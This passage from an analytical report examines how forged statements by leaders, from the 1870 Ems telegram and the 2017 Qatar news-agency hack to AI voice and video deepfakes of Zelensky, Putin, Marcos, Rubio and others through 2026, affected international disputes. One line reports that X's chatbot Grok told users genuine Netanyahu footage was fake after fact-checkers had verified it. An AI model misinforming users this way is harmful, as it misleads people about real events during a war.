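If public statements bound leaders as tightly as in Fearon's models, forgery removes a third of the target's confidence in a threat. If half of all unresolved leaders were bluffing anyway, forgery lowers that confidence by only 0.04, because the target was already ignoring threats and judging the leader by other evidence. Trachtenberg's cases and Snyder and Borghard's suggest that most crises fit this second situation.

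The target's behaviour changes only in the second row, where audience costs deter most bluffs but not all. Before forgery, the target conceded to every threat and never fought, but with forgery it resists every threat and fights the 30 resolved leaders in every 100. A moderate audience cost can thus prevent war even when it is too weak to make threats fully believable.

The evidence suggests that such cases are uncommon but do occur. The voters surveyed would punish a leader for a broken threat if they noticed it and had no better explanation for the retreat. But leaders usually speak too vaguely to be caught breaking a threat, and adversaries have often looked elsewhere for evidence of resolve. Forgery could therefore do the most damage when a leader who faces a free press and a hawkish public makes an explicit threat, and an adversary with little other information is close to giving way.

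## What happened when leaders' words were forged before AI?

Past cases are a better guide than surveys to what a government does when someone forges a foreign leader's words during a real dispute. There are a few such cases, and the best documented comes from Qatar, a small, gas-rich monarchy on the Persian Gulf. In May 2017 hackers planted invented remarks by its ruler, Emir Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, on the website of the state news agency. Less than two weeks later, four Arab states cut their ties with Qatar. The remarks contained no threat, but other governments still had to judge whether the emir had really made them and decide how to respond.

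### The speech the emir never gave

Qatar had been quarrelling for years with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, which objected to its support for the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and to Al Jazeera, the television network it funds. The three states believed that Qatar had broken a promise to change course that it made in a 2014 pact, the Riyadh Agreement. On 20 and 21 May 2017 President Trump met Arab and Muslim leaders in Riyadh, where his hosts presented Iran as the main source of the region's troubles.

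The hackers had been inside the news agency's system since 19 April, according to Qatari findings reported in *Hacking of Qatar website was 'planned in advance'*, a post on the Arab politics website al-bab. They seem to have collected the staff's login details, which let them publish stories the way the agency's journalists did. At 12.13 a.m. on 24 May they posted a report of a military graduation ceremony held the day before. It quoted the emir as calling Iran an "Islamic power", praising the Palestinian group Hamas and suggesting that Trump might not last long in office.

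The forgers claimed the emir had spoken at a real ceremony, where television cameras had filmed him. His supposed words also went out on the agency's Twitter feed and ran in a ticker under a video of the ceremony on its YouTube channel. Qatari television summarised them in subtitles and a voiceover while showing footage in which he wasn't speaking.

Qatar denied the remarks almost at once. In its *Statement by GCO Director in response to NBC News*, Qatar's Government Communications Office said it had alerted all regional broadcasters within 45 minutes, and that media everywhere except in Saudi Arabia and the UAE promptly acknowledged the correction. State-backed media in those two countries kept quoting the remarks all day, according to Reuters' *Gulf rift reopens as Qatar decries hacked comments by emir* (2017). The Saudi newspaper Okaz accused Qatar of siding with "the enemies of the nation",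 and Saudi Arabia and the UAE blocked Al Jazeera's main website.

Al Arabiya, a Saudi-owned channel, claimed to have evidence that there had been no hack. The remarks had appeared on Qatari television and on the agency's Instagram, Facebook and Google Plus accounts, and the channel thought nobody could easily have hacked all of these at once. al-bab's *Qatar's hacking claim* (2017) pointed out that staff who believed the story on their own website would have posted it to the other accounts as usual, and television editors would have written their captions from it. The copies would therefore have existed whether or not the original was genuine.

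The lack of a recording was more informative. Suppose that if an emir spoke at a filmed ceremony, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that no recording appeared. Someone who first thought it 50 per cent likely that he had spoken should then lower that estimate to about 5 per cent, and someone who was 90 per cent sure should lower it to 31 per cent. But Qatar controlled the cameras and could have suppressed the tape. If that possibility raises the chance of no recording to 50 per cent, the first person's estimate should fall only to 33 per cent.

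Jassim Mater Kunji, a producer at Al Jazeera's English channel, then came forward as a witness. He had taken part in the ceremony as a cadet and said that the emir "didn't make any speech at all", according to al-bab's *Report of Qatar emir's 'inflammatory speech' was faked* (2017). Kunji worked for a Qatari-owned network, but other Qataris said the same, and nobody produced a recording to contradict them. Al-bab had left the question open in its first post but now concluded that the report was fake. Meanwhile, a Gulf News editorial in the UAE repeated the argument about multiple copies.

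On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations. Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border and gave Qatari residents 14 days to leave. Later that month the four states presented 13 "non-negotiable" demands, including the closure of Al Jazeera, and Qatar rejected them. Turkey's parliament rushed through a bill to send more troops to Qatar. The boycott lasted until January 2021.

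In July the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had evidence implicating the UAE, in a story The Independent ran as *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*. Officials said that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the forged report appeared, but they didn't know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else to do it. The UAE's ambassador in Washington called the Post's story false, and its minister of state for foreign affairs, Anwar Gargash, denied it again in London. Khaleej Times' *UAE rejects allegations of hacking Qatari news agency* also cited an earlier report that the FBI had blamed freelance Russian hackers. Both accounts could be true if the UAE hired those hackers.

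Qatari officials showed the news site Quartz server records in which about 80 per cent of the clicks on the agency's site that night came from the UAE. One mobile phone user there had been refreshing the home page, was the first to open the story, and returned to it more than 40 times in the next half hour. The records came from Qatar, the accuser, but if they are accurate, someone in the UAE was waiting for the story to appear. They don't show who that person worked for.

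### How far the forgery caused the crisis

The four governments said they broke with Qatar for reasons other than the emir's remarks. The Saudi government's statement, published in The National's *Saudi Arabia statement on severing Qatar ties*, accused Qatar of violations going back to 1995, supporting terrorist groups and breaking the Riyadh Agreement, and did not mention the speech. Arab News' *UAE FM Anwar Gargash on Qatar* (2017) reports that Gargash told CNN the break came from "an accumulation" of Qatari behaviour.

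The UAE's own announcement, *UAE supports statements of Kingdom of Bahrain and Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2017), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, comes closer to mentioning the forged remarks. In it, the UAE accuses Qatar of violating the declaration issued at the Riyadh summit on 21 May, but doesn't specify an act. The charge may refer to the remarks, since they were the best-known thing the emir had supposedly done in the intervening two weeks that contradicted the declaration.

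Evidence also suggests that someone had prepared a campaign against Qatar before the hack. Jones (2019), in *Propaganda, Fake News, and Fake Trends*, looked for automated Twitter accounts by finding batches created at about the same time. In one sample he found 234 accounts set up in April 2017, with biographies that attacked Qatar's ruling family. A hashtag that called Qatar the bankroller of terror was trending three days before news of the remarks broke. In a sample from 27 May, 3,470 of the accounts that mentioned Qatar had been created that month, compared with an average of about 318 for each month of the previous five years. Jones worked at a Qatari university, and the accounts' creation dates don't show who ran them. Even so, the April accounts can't have been a response to the crisis, though the surge in May might have been.

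Jones borrows a distinction between an orchestrated pretext, which a government creates to excuse aggression, and a pretext of convenience, an event it uses to push through a policy it already had. If the American officials were right, the speech was an orchestrated pretext for the UAE. It may have been only a pretext of convenience for Saudi Arabia, since the officials didn't know whether the other states had taken part.

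Ünver (2017), in *Can Fake News Lead to War?*, written a week after the break with Qatar, argued that the intention to escalate already existed and that the false stories may not have affected the decision at all. The earlier history supports him, because Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had withdrawn their ambassadors in 2014 without a forged speech to prompt them.

Old grievances can't explain why the four states acted in June 2017. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, noted that the age of the complaints left observers guessing about the timing. Reuters' *U.S. State Department 'mystified' by Gulf states on Qatar* (2017) reports that the department was "mystified" that the Gulf states had not published details of their case. One alternative explanation, which Snopes takes from the Financial Times, is that Qatar paid up to $1 billion in April to free kidnapped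 Qataris. Its neighbours said the money had gone to militants, while Qatar said it had paid the Iraqi government.

Quartz suggested that the forgery was aimed at roughly one person, the American president. But when Trump appeared to take credit for the boycott on Twitter, he cited conversations with leaders in Riyadh, where "all reference was pointing to Qatar". Those conversations took place before the speech was forged.

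Good Authority's *A plague of Twitter bots is roiling the Middle East* calls the hack the first recorded cyberattack to provoke a long international crisis. That is fair if "provoke" means setting off a crisis that others had prepared. The forgery probably affected the timing of the break and the public case for it more than it affected what the four governments wanted. It may also have made them less flexible, because after their media had spent two weeks denouncing the words attributed to the emir, a government that accepted his denial would have had to explain why.

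Qatar's case differs from the model, in which the forger has to convince the target to win a concession. The governments that acted against Qatar may never have believed the speech, and one of them may have ordered the forgery. The speech was useful for persuading others, such as their own citizens and their American ally, so better checks in the four foreign ministries would have changed little.

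### A shortened telegram and a genuine one

In 1870 an editor misled the public by leaving out parts of a telegram. France feared that a relative of King William I of Prussia would take the Spanish throne. The relative withdrew, but the French ambassador, Count Benedetti, approached the king at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise never to consent to such a candidacy again. The king refused. Later he sent an aide to tell Benedetti that he had received confirmation of the withdrawal, which the ambassador already knew about, and had nothing more to say to him. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, was told of this by telegram and allowed to decide whether to inform the press, according to the text he printed in his memoirs.

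Bismarck shortened the Ems telegram and released it on 13 July. *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch* contains both texts. In the shorter one, the king declined to see the ambassador again and had an aide say that he "had nothing further to communicate". Without the king's reason, a polite end to the matter looked like a snub. Bismarck later wrote that the effect came from the form of the announcement, which made it seem decisive, and not from stronger words. France declared war six days later.

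Bismarck had an interest in presenting the war as his own work. The French government was already risking war before the telegram appeared, because it had pressed for a guarantee after getting the withdrawal it wanted. Still, nobody could easily disown the text, because the chancellor had issued it with the king's permission and almost every word was true. A modern check on who issued the statement would have found it genuine.

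In 1917, by contrast, people doubted a message that was real. Germany's foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, had secretly proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the First World War, under which Mexico would recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers intercepted the telegram and passed it to the American government, and American newspapers printed it on 1 March. Many readers suspected a British forgery. Britain badly wanted the United States in the war, and it couldn't explain how it had obtained the text without revealing that it was reading German codes.

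Zimmermann could have exploited this suspicion by calling the telegram a fake. Instead he publicly admitted on 3 March that he had sent it, which ended most of the argument. The United States declared war on 6 April, although German submarine attacks on shipping were also pushing it toward war.

The telegram was convincing partly because Zimmermann had never meant Americans to read it. A speech aimed at an adversary may be a bluff, so a secret offer to a possible ally is better evidence of what a government intends. A forger may therefore prefer to invent a leak, which seems more candid than a speech and which nobody expects reporters to have witnessed. Only a handful of people could say what a foreign secretary had written in cipher, whereas hundreds knew whether the emir had spoken at his ceremony.

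### A spliced tape and a hoax call

In 1983 members of Crass, a British anarchist punk band, made a fake leak of this kind. They spliced recordings of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher into a telephone conversation in which the two seemed to discuss cynical conduct in the Falklands War and a nuclear war in Europe. They sent the tape anonymously to newspapers before the British general election that June. Journalists were wary of it, and it had no visible effect on relations between Britain and the United States.

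American officials blamed the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, but in January 1984 the British newspaper The Observer traced the tape to the band. The officials had misidentified the source, as happened with the 1998 computer intrusions. In a tenser month, an unfounded accusation against Moscow might have done more harm than the tape.

On 28 November 2008, while gunmen from a Pakistan-based militant group were still fighting in Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Zardari's staff put the call through without the usual checks, and Pakistan placed its air force on high alert for about a day.

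Foreign diplomats asked Mukherjee about the threat, and he said he had made no such call. Pakistani officials insisted for a while that it had come from a number at the Indian foreign ministry. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was a militant in a Pakistani prison.

Of these cases, this one is closest to the forged threat in the model. The caller wanted the target to react and chose a night when Pakistan had good reason to expect Indian retaliation, so the threat was believable with little support. Pakistan's officials could have checked by calling Delhi back or by asking their own foreign minister, who was visiting India that week.

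### Why some forgeries worked

| | What was false | Channel | Response from the supposed speaker | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ems, 1870** | A missing explanation | Official release to the press | No denial | War within six days |
| **Zimmermann, 1917** | Nothing | Intercepted telegram in newspapers | Admission after two days | Helped bring the United States into the war |
| **Reagan–Thatcher, 1983** | The whole conversation | Anonymous tape | Denial, widely believed | No visible change |
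| **Hoax call, 2008** | The caller's identity | Telephone call to the president | Denial, disputed at first | Air force alert for about a day |
| **Qatar, 2017** | The whole speech | State news agency | Denial within 45 minutes, rejected by hostile neighbours | Diplomatic break 12 days later |

The tape was the only forgery in the table that used the leaders' actual voices, and it achieved the least. It arrived anonymously, whereas the Ems text and the emir's speech came from offices that normally published their leaders' words. The hoax caller had no such office behind him, but Zardari's staff treated him as if he did. A few famous cases can't prove that the channel matters more than the quality of the fake, since historians have little reason to remember forgeries that nobody noticed. But forged text on an official site needed no voice or picture to take effect.

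The Qatar case is also a rough test of how much the audience's motives matter. Media across the region saw the same story and received the same denial within the same hour. By Qatar's account, only outlets in Saudi Arabia and the UAE kept repeating the quotations. The forgery was the same everywhere, so its quality can't explain the difference. Those outlets differed from the rest in that their governments were in a dispute with Qatar and had power over what they published.

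The forgers had also picked words that suited those outlets. The remarks were close to Qatar's known position, and al-bab thought they could easily reflect what the emir said in private, so many people could treat whether he had actually said them as a technicality. Such a forgery gives its audience almost no new information about the leader, which makes it easy to believe but of little use as evidence. A government can still use it as an occasion to act on what it already thinks.

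The lack of independent reporting made this easier. Ünver argues that authoritarian states are less able than democracies to handle false stories in a crisis, because they restrict the journalists and civic groups that would check those stories. The Ems case is a partial counterexample, since French newspapers were free enough in 1870 to argue about the telegram, and many still called for war.

### What AI makes cheaper

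The month of access to the agency's network probably took the most effort in the Qatar forgery, and even that needed little skill. Qatar's interior ministry described the hackers' methods as advanced, and a Qatari official said that they must have had state resources. But Motherboard's *The hack that caused a crisis in the Middle East was easy* cites sources close to the investigation who said that the agency's security was so poor that almost anyone could have got in. Qatar also had a reason to make the attackers sound formidable. AI can help people break into computers, but it would have saved these hackers little effort.

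AI would have helped the forgers most by supplying the recording they lacked, since its absence was one of the main reasons for doubt. Today a forger could take the footage of the emir at the ceremony, add a cloned voice and release the clip with the text. Suppose a genuine speech would leave a recording 95 per cent of the time and a forger supplies a convincing fake 90 per cent of the time. Someone who thought there was an even chance that the emir had spoken would put it at 51 per cent after seeing the clip. The recording would provide almost no evidence either way, and the judgement would depend on witnesses such as Kunji.

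The tape-makers of 1983 faced a different limit, because they could use only phrases that Reagan and Thatcher had already recorded, whereas a cloned voice can be made to say anything. The hoax caller of 2008 had to rely on the president's staff not knowing Mukherjee's voice well, or not listening for it. A voice clone would remove much of the risk of being recognised as an impostor, but the recipient could still hang up and dial the ministry's number.

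Language models also reduce the work needed to support a forgery. The false report from Qatar appeared in both Arabic and English, and a model can translate a speech in seconds. The many duplicated biographies among the accounts that Jones studied helped to give them away, but a model can write thousands of different ones. A model can also help to build an imitation of a real website. In July 2017 Reuters circulated a false story, taken from a fake copy of a Swiss news website, that six Arab countries had written to football's governing body asking it to take the 2022 World Cup away from Qatar. Reuters withdrew the story after the governing body denied receiving any such letter.

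If video had been easy to fake, it would have made the most difference to neutral observers, who were waiting to see whether a recording of the emir would appear. Saudi and Emirati editors had published the words attributed to him without one.

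## What have AI forgeries of leaders done in real disputes?

Forgers can now use fake voices and faces, which the hackers in Qatar did not have. Since 2022 they have imitated presidents, foreign ministers and a general, mostly during wars or tense disputes. Reporters and fact-checkers have recorded how far many of these fakes spread and how quickly officials denied them. It is much harder to establish whether any foreign government believed one.

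### Orders to a leader's own side

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), they used its news ticker to tell viewers that President Volodymyr Zelensky had fled Kyiv and that Ukrainians should give up their weapons. A forged video on the channel's website and on social media showed Zelensky at a lectern, also telling Ukrainians to give up their weapons. "You should not die in this war," he appeared to say, according to the AI Incident Database.

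On 2 March, before the deepfake of Zelensky appeared, Ukraine's land forces asked people on Facebook to imagine him announcing a surrender on television, and told them that any such video would be fake. *Purported Deepfake of Ukrainian President Zelensky Aired on Television Station Website* (Hendrix, 2022) describes a similar warning from a government communications centre. When the deepfake appeared, viewers quickly noticed that the accent was wrong. Zelensky answered the same day with a video of his own, and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the forgery.

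In Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness says that Ukraine's early warning and quick denial helped slow the video's spread in the West. The fake was also crude, so nobody can tell how much the warning contributed. Issuing the warning carried little risk for Ukraine. Soldiers might have ignored a real surrender announcement because of it, but Zelensky was very unlikely to make one.

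DFRLab also found commenters in Russia who guessed that Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind. They mistook his true denial for a retreat, though there is no sign that Russian officials made the same mistake.

On 5 June 2023 hackers aimed a similar forgery at Russians. They interrupted radio broadcasts in the Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov regions, near the Ukrainian border, with a message in a voice very like Vladimir Putin's. Semafor reported that it also aired on television. The message said that Ukrainian troops had invaded three Russian regions with Washington's support, and declared martial law, a general mobilisation and an evacuation. The Moscow Times (2023) thought AI had probably generated it. The radio station MIR said the hack lasted about 40 minutes, according to VOA's *Russian Radio Hacked With Fake Putin Message* (2023), and the Kremlin's spokesman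 confirmed the hack the same day.

The speech was plausible because Ukraine was preparing a counteroffensive and Belgorod was under heavy shelling. Nobody seems to have measured how many listeners believed it. Foreign governments would have had reason to take it seriously, since mobilisation is one of the costly signals Fearon listed. But a real mobilisation also produces call-up papers and troop trains, so other states would soon have noticed their absence.

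In a Brookings study of wartime deepfakes, Byman and colleagues listed falsifying military orders, sowing confusion, and lending legitimacy to wars and uprisings among the likely uses. They expected such attempts to fail often. The forged orders of 2022 and 2023 had no publicly visible effect.

### A president's call to retaliate

In April 2024, a forged audio clip imitated the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., saying he had told his soldiers to "retaliate against China if necessary". The clip played over pictures of the South China Sea, where the Philippines and China have competing claims. VERA Files' *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte’s ‘gentlemen’s agreement’ with China treason FAKE* (2024) found it on TikTok as early as 20 April. It had 149,900 likes by the time it came down.

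The president's communications office denied the order on 23 April. Zagrusvon (2025), in *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat*, estimates that the clip had first appeared three to four days earlier. News organisations repeated the denial within hours, but Zagrusvon found no sign that any platform had labelled the clip as AI-made.

The forger chose the moment and the words well. The Philippines and the United States were about to begin a large joint military exercise. On 10 April, Marcos had said he was "horrified" by the idea that a secret agreement with China, allegedly made by his predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte, had compromised Philippine territory. A senator had said the agreement would be treason if it existed. In the clip, Marcos himself called it treason, which went one step further than his real statements.

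There is no public sign that China responded. Its officials could see that Philippine forces were not attacking, and they could ask the Philippine embassy in Beijing. Marcos's greater risk was that Filipinos who liked the forged order would see a denial as backing down. His office avoided this by denying only the order itself. It said that "no such directive exists nor has been made" (SCMP, *Philippines says ‘foreign actor’ behind Marcos Jnr deepfake*), without mentioning China or changing his real position on the dispute.

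### An admission in an enemy's voice

On 7 May 2025 India launched missile strikes on Pakistan, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir. The next day a clip circulated in which Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to confirm the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a press conference he had given in December 2024. The forger had added new audio, most likely with AI.

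Several Indian news organisations reported the forged admission as fact on 8 May. The Times of India later rewrote its article, and The Statesman and the Free Press Journal took theirs down. Chatterjee reports in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that the forensic expert Hany Farid had confirmed by 9 May that the video was fake. According to an article on Magzter, people shared the clip nearly 700,000 times on X, though that may be the number of views.

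India would have had reason to claim that it had shot down two jets whether or not it had. Pakistan had every reason to deny it, so an admission from its own spokesman looked like strong evidence. A forger can fake an admission to exploit the credibility that comes from speaking against one's own interest. Viewers would also have found the fake hard to spot. An Indian fact-checker points out in The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict* that most Indians don't know how Pakistani leaders sound, partly because India blocks many Pakistani news channels.

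Other fakes showed Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat and India's foreign minister apologising for the strikes. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) examined 437 misleading posts on X, only 73 of which carried Community Notes, which are user-written corrections. Much of the false material was old footage from other events. The centre concluded that online falsehoods contributed to the real escalation. But posts and broadcasts can't show why either government acted, and the Indian air force could use its own radar and pilots' reports to determine what it had hit.

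### A voice in a minister's messages

In mid-June 2025 someone using an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025) describes two voicemails and a text message that invited the recipient to talk on Signal.

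The State Department thought the impostor posing as Marco Rubio probably wanted access to information or accounts, and it warned all its embassies on 3 July. One official said the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). In May, people had reported calls from a voice that sounded like President Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

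Although the attempt was unrelated to a dispute, it mattered because officials normally check a doubtful public statement by contacting each other privately. Calling back on a known number would expose such an impostor, but a voicemail in an app tempts the recipient to reply there.

### Forged statements in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran around the start of March 2026. Many of the AI fakes from the first weeks showed invented events, such as huge explosions in Tel Aviv and missile hits on American warships. QOSHE's *Deepfakes are Already Shaping Opinions Around Conflicts* (2026) attributes them to Iran, citing a report by Cyabra, a company that tracks influence campaigns. It suggests that Iran wanted to raise morale at home, win over foreign publics and make the war less popular in the United States and Israel. Iran could achieve these aims without deceiving an enemy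 government.

The forged statement that got furthest was plain text. On 5 August an anonymous X account based in India quoted Ahmad Vahidi, the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, as saying that Iran would keep working on nuclear weapons as long as the United States and Israel had them. According to *How A Fake Iran Nuclear Claim Travelled From India To Netanyahu* (Dwivedi, 2026), no speech, video or credible Iranian report contains the quote.

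Stephen N R, in *From India to Israel to US*, traces how the quotation spread. A second Indian account repeated it, then a popular Israeli account, and then the Israeli television station Channel 14, which presented it as Iran's first public admission that it was seeking a bomb. The same day, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said in a speech in Jerusalem that Vahidi had been "explicitly declaring" this intention. The American ambassador to the United Nations reposted the claim, and Fox News discussed it on air. Iran had denied the quotation by 9 August, when Ynet's *How a fake Iranian nuclear quote reached Netanyahu* (2026) reported its origin. Fox News later called the quotation "unverified and inaccurate", and the ambassador's post disappeared.

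The only part of the original post known to be AI-generated was a cartoon of a mushroom cloud, and nobody knows who invented the words. 凤凰网's *伊朗在研制核弹”？* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times' findings, notes that the quotation spread three days after Trump halted attacks on Iran to allow peace talks. Darren Linvill, who tracks propaganda at Clemson University, thinks whoever invented it wanted to wreck the talks. But the account that first posted it had often spread false stories, so its owner may only have wanted attention.

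Like the speech attributed to the emir of Qatar, the quotation appealed to people who already agreed with its message. Netanyahu had argued for years that Iran wanted a bomb, and an admission by an Iranian general would be better evidence than his own word. His spokesman did not explain how the quotation got into Netanyahu's speech. No evidence has emerged that it changed an Israeli or American military plan or negotiating position.

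Also in August, pro-Russian Telegram channels circulated deepfakes in which two Ukrainian members of parliament seemed to call for surrender. NewsGuard, which tracks false news, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). These fakes are harder to spot because fewer Ukrainians would recognise a lawmaker's voice than Zelensky's, but a lawmaker can't surrender on the country's behalf.

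In early November, forged clips showed the foreign ministers of India and Russia quarrelling. India's S. Jaishankar appeared to complain that a Russian minister had mocked his appeal for peace, and Russia's Sergey Lavrov appeared to say that trade did not entitle India to interfere in Russia's foreign policy. Each clip made the other more believable. Anika K (2026), in *Deepfakes of Indian and Russian Foreign Affairs Ministers Go Viral*, traced the Jaishankar footage to an interview posted on 1 November. India's foreign ministry had called that clip fake by 4 November. The two ministries knew what they had said to each other, so the clips could mislead only outsiders.

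| Forgery | Reach | First official denial | Known effect on another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zelensky, March 2022** | Hacked television channel, social media | Same day | None |
| **Putin, June 2023** | About 40 minutes on air | Same day | None |
| **Marcos, April 2024** | 149,900 likes on TikTok | After three to four days | None |
| **Pakistani general, May 2025** | Several Indian news outlets, perhaps 700,000 views on X | Unclear; fact-checkers exposed it within about a day | None |
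| **Rubio, June 2025** | Three foreign ministers, two American politicians | Embassies warned after two to three weeks | None |
| **Vahidi, August 2026 (text)** | Israeli and American television | Within four days | Quoted by a prime minister |
| **Ukrainian lawmakers, August 2026** | About 130,000 views | Unclear | None |
| **Jaishankar and Lavrov, November 2026** | Not measured | Within three days of the original footage | None |

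Officials responded fastest to forgeries aired on hacked broadcasters, because people noticed them at once. A clip on TikTok can circulate for days before a president's staff hear of it.

### Genuine recordings taken for fakes

Audiences also reject real recordings. In an early case, President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 while visiting Saudi Arabia, and for weeks his officials said little about his health. He looked stiff and hardly blinked in a recorded New Year's address on 31 December, and some of his opponents suggested that the video was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and called for an uprising, but loyal forces defeated them within hours.

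The soldiers' statement doesn't clearly support the common claim among commentators that a supposed deepfake provoked this coup attempt. It said the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, which a genuine video of a sick man could also do. Forensic examiners later found no sign that the footage was fabricated. Officials had kept silent about Bongo's stroke, which gave people good reason to distrust what they released, so one video could do little to reassure the public.

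Sudan's war, which began in April 2023, produced a longer-lasting case. The army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, was fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Early in the war the army's supporters claimed that Hemedti was dead and that AI had generated every new recording of him. Others suggested that a twin or a humanoid robot was standing in for him, and some well-known politicians endorsed the claim that he was dead.

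*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports, in which 378 people had seen a video of Hemedti after rumours of his death began. 52.6 per cent of them believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure. If that is typical of Sudanese audiences, any threat or ceasefire offer he recorded would have reached many people who doubted he was alive. This differs from the liar's dividend, because Hemedti wanted people to believe his recordings and had not disowned any.

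People judged a forged recording from the same war in much the same way. In March 2024 the news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which Burhan seemed to discuss an attack on civilians, and Beam Reports found that AI had generated it. Of the 106 most popular comments, 82 per cent expressed distrust and 9 per cent expressed acceptance. Some commenters who accepted the recording defended what Burhan seemed to be planning. Only about a tenth of the sceptics' reasons concerned AI, while 37 per cent concerned Gould's reputation or motives. A more convincing fake from a more trusted source might therefore have fooled many of those who rejected this one.

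Members of the public used AI to make a recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians, as satire or as a warning about deepfakes, and Sudan's national television broadcast it. The country's ruling council also posted an AI-generated video of a mountain region on its official accounts, which makes it harder for the public to trust footage from official accounts.

Netanyahu had far better means of proving that he was alive, but in March 2026, during the second week of the Iran war, social media users claimed that he was dead. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times between 9 and 17 March, according to *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026). After he gave a press conference on 12 March, some viewers thought they saw six fingers on one of his hands and took this as a sign of AI. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, reported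 that X's built-in chatbot, Grok, told users the footage was fake even though fact-checkers had already shown that it was real.

TPS-IL's *Netanyahu Takes a Coffee Break to Swipe at Online Death Claims* (2026) describes a video, released on 15 March, in which Netanyahu buys a coffee and offers to let viewers count his fingers. BOOM found that each new proof that he was alive brought more claims of AI fabrication. Farid had predicted this doubt in 2022, after the Zelensky fake, when he said that some viewers might ask whether Zelensky's next television appearance was real.

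The press conference contained a real threat. Tuquero's fact-check of the six-finger claim lists among its sources a Reuters report that Netanyahu had threatened Iran's new leader. Anyone who thought the footage was fake would have missed a genuine warning from a head of government. There is no sign that Iran's leaders made this mistake. The Revolutionary Guards did vow to assassinate Netanyahu if he was still alive, but Iran had reason to encourage the rumour that he was dead because it gained from it. Israeli aircraft were also bombing Iran at the time, so Iran's leaders didn't need a recording to judge Israel's resolve.

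A government that uses AI video can make its own recordings less credible. In the months before the war, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that an Israeli-backed campaign had used AI-generated videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that Netanyahu's need to prove he was alive shows that "the risk cuts both ways". Byman and colleagues had anticipated that democracies would want to use deepfakes, and proposed that the United States set up a multi-agency review to weigh the benefits and risks before using one against a high-profile target.

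### Has any government acted on an AI forgery?

None of these cases shows a government changing a military or diplomatic decision because it believed an AI forgery. The Vahidi quotation came closest, but it was text that anyone could have typed without AI, and its known effects on governments were a passage in a speech and a post by an ambassador. Older methods of deception have had larger effects. The 2008 hoax call put Pakistan's air force on alert, and in December 2016 a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

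The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that governments are safe, partly because they could easily check the forgeries of the past few years. Delhi could ask Moscow what Lavrov had said, and Beijing could watch Philippine ships. Nobody has yet released a convincing fake ultimatum, with a short deadline, to a government that had no contact with the supposed speaker. Forgers can also fake the evidence officials use to check statements. In October 2026, AI-altered photographs exaggerated North Korean artillery activity near the border with South Korea, according to *AI deepfakes of North Korean troops expose South Korea’s crisis response risks* (Park, 2026). Seoul can watch the border itself, but many governments would depend on published pictures.

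A government that had been fooled would also have good reason to hide it. The public learned of the Rubio messages about three weeks after they were sent, and only because journalists obtained a diplomatic cable, which did not name the ministers. If a minister had believed the impostor and shared something sensitive, neither that minister's government nor Washington would have wanted to say so. Historians may not learn of such cases until the archives open, as happened with the Berlin crisis.

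There are also only seven AI forgeries in the table, leaving out the Vahidi quotation. If such forgeries fooled a foreign government one time in ten, there would still be a 48 per cent chance that none of the seven had done so. If only a quarter of such mistakes became public, the chance of seeing no case would be 84 per cent. Someone who initially thought rates of one in ten and zero were equally likely should then still give the higher rate a 46 per cent chance. Most of the seven were aimed at the public, so they are even weaker evidence about governments than this calculation suggests.

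The opposite mistake would be even harder to detect. If a government ignored a real threat because it thought the recording was fake, outsiders would think it had simply decided to resist.

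## How can a statement be proved to come from a leader?

Governments could prove who spoke for them long before voice cloning. A new ambassador arrives with a letter of credence, in which his head of state asks the host's head of state to believe what he says on his government's behalf. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires the host state to agree beforehand to receive him. Its officials then know him personally, so if he delivers a threat, they know who sent it.

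### What diplomats already use

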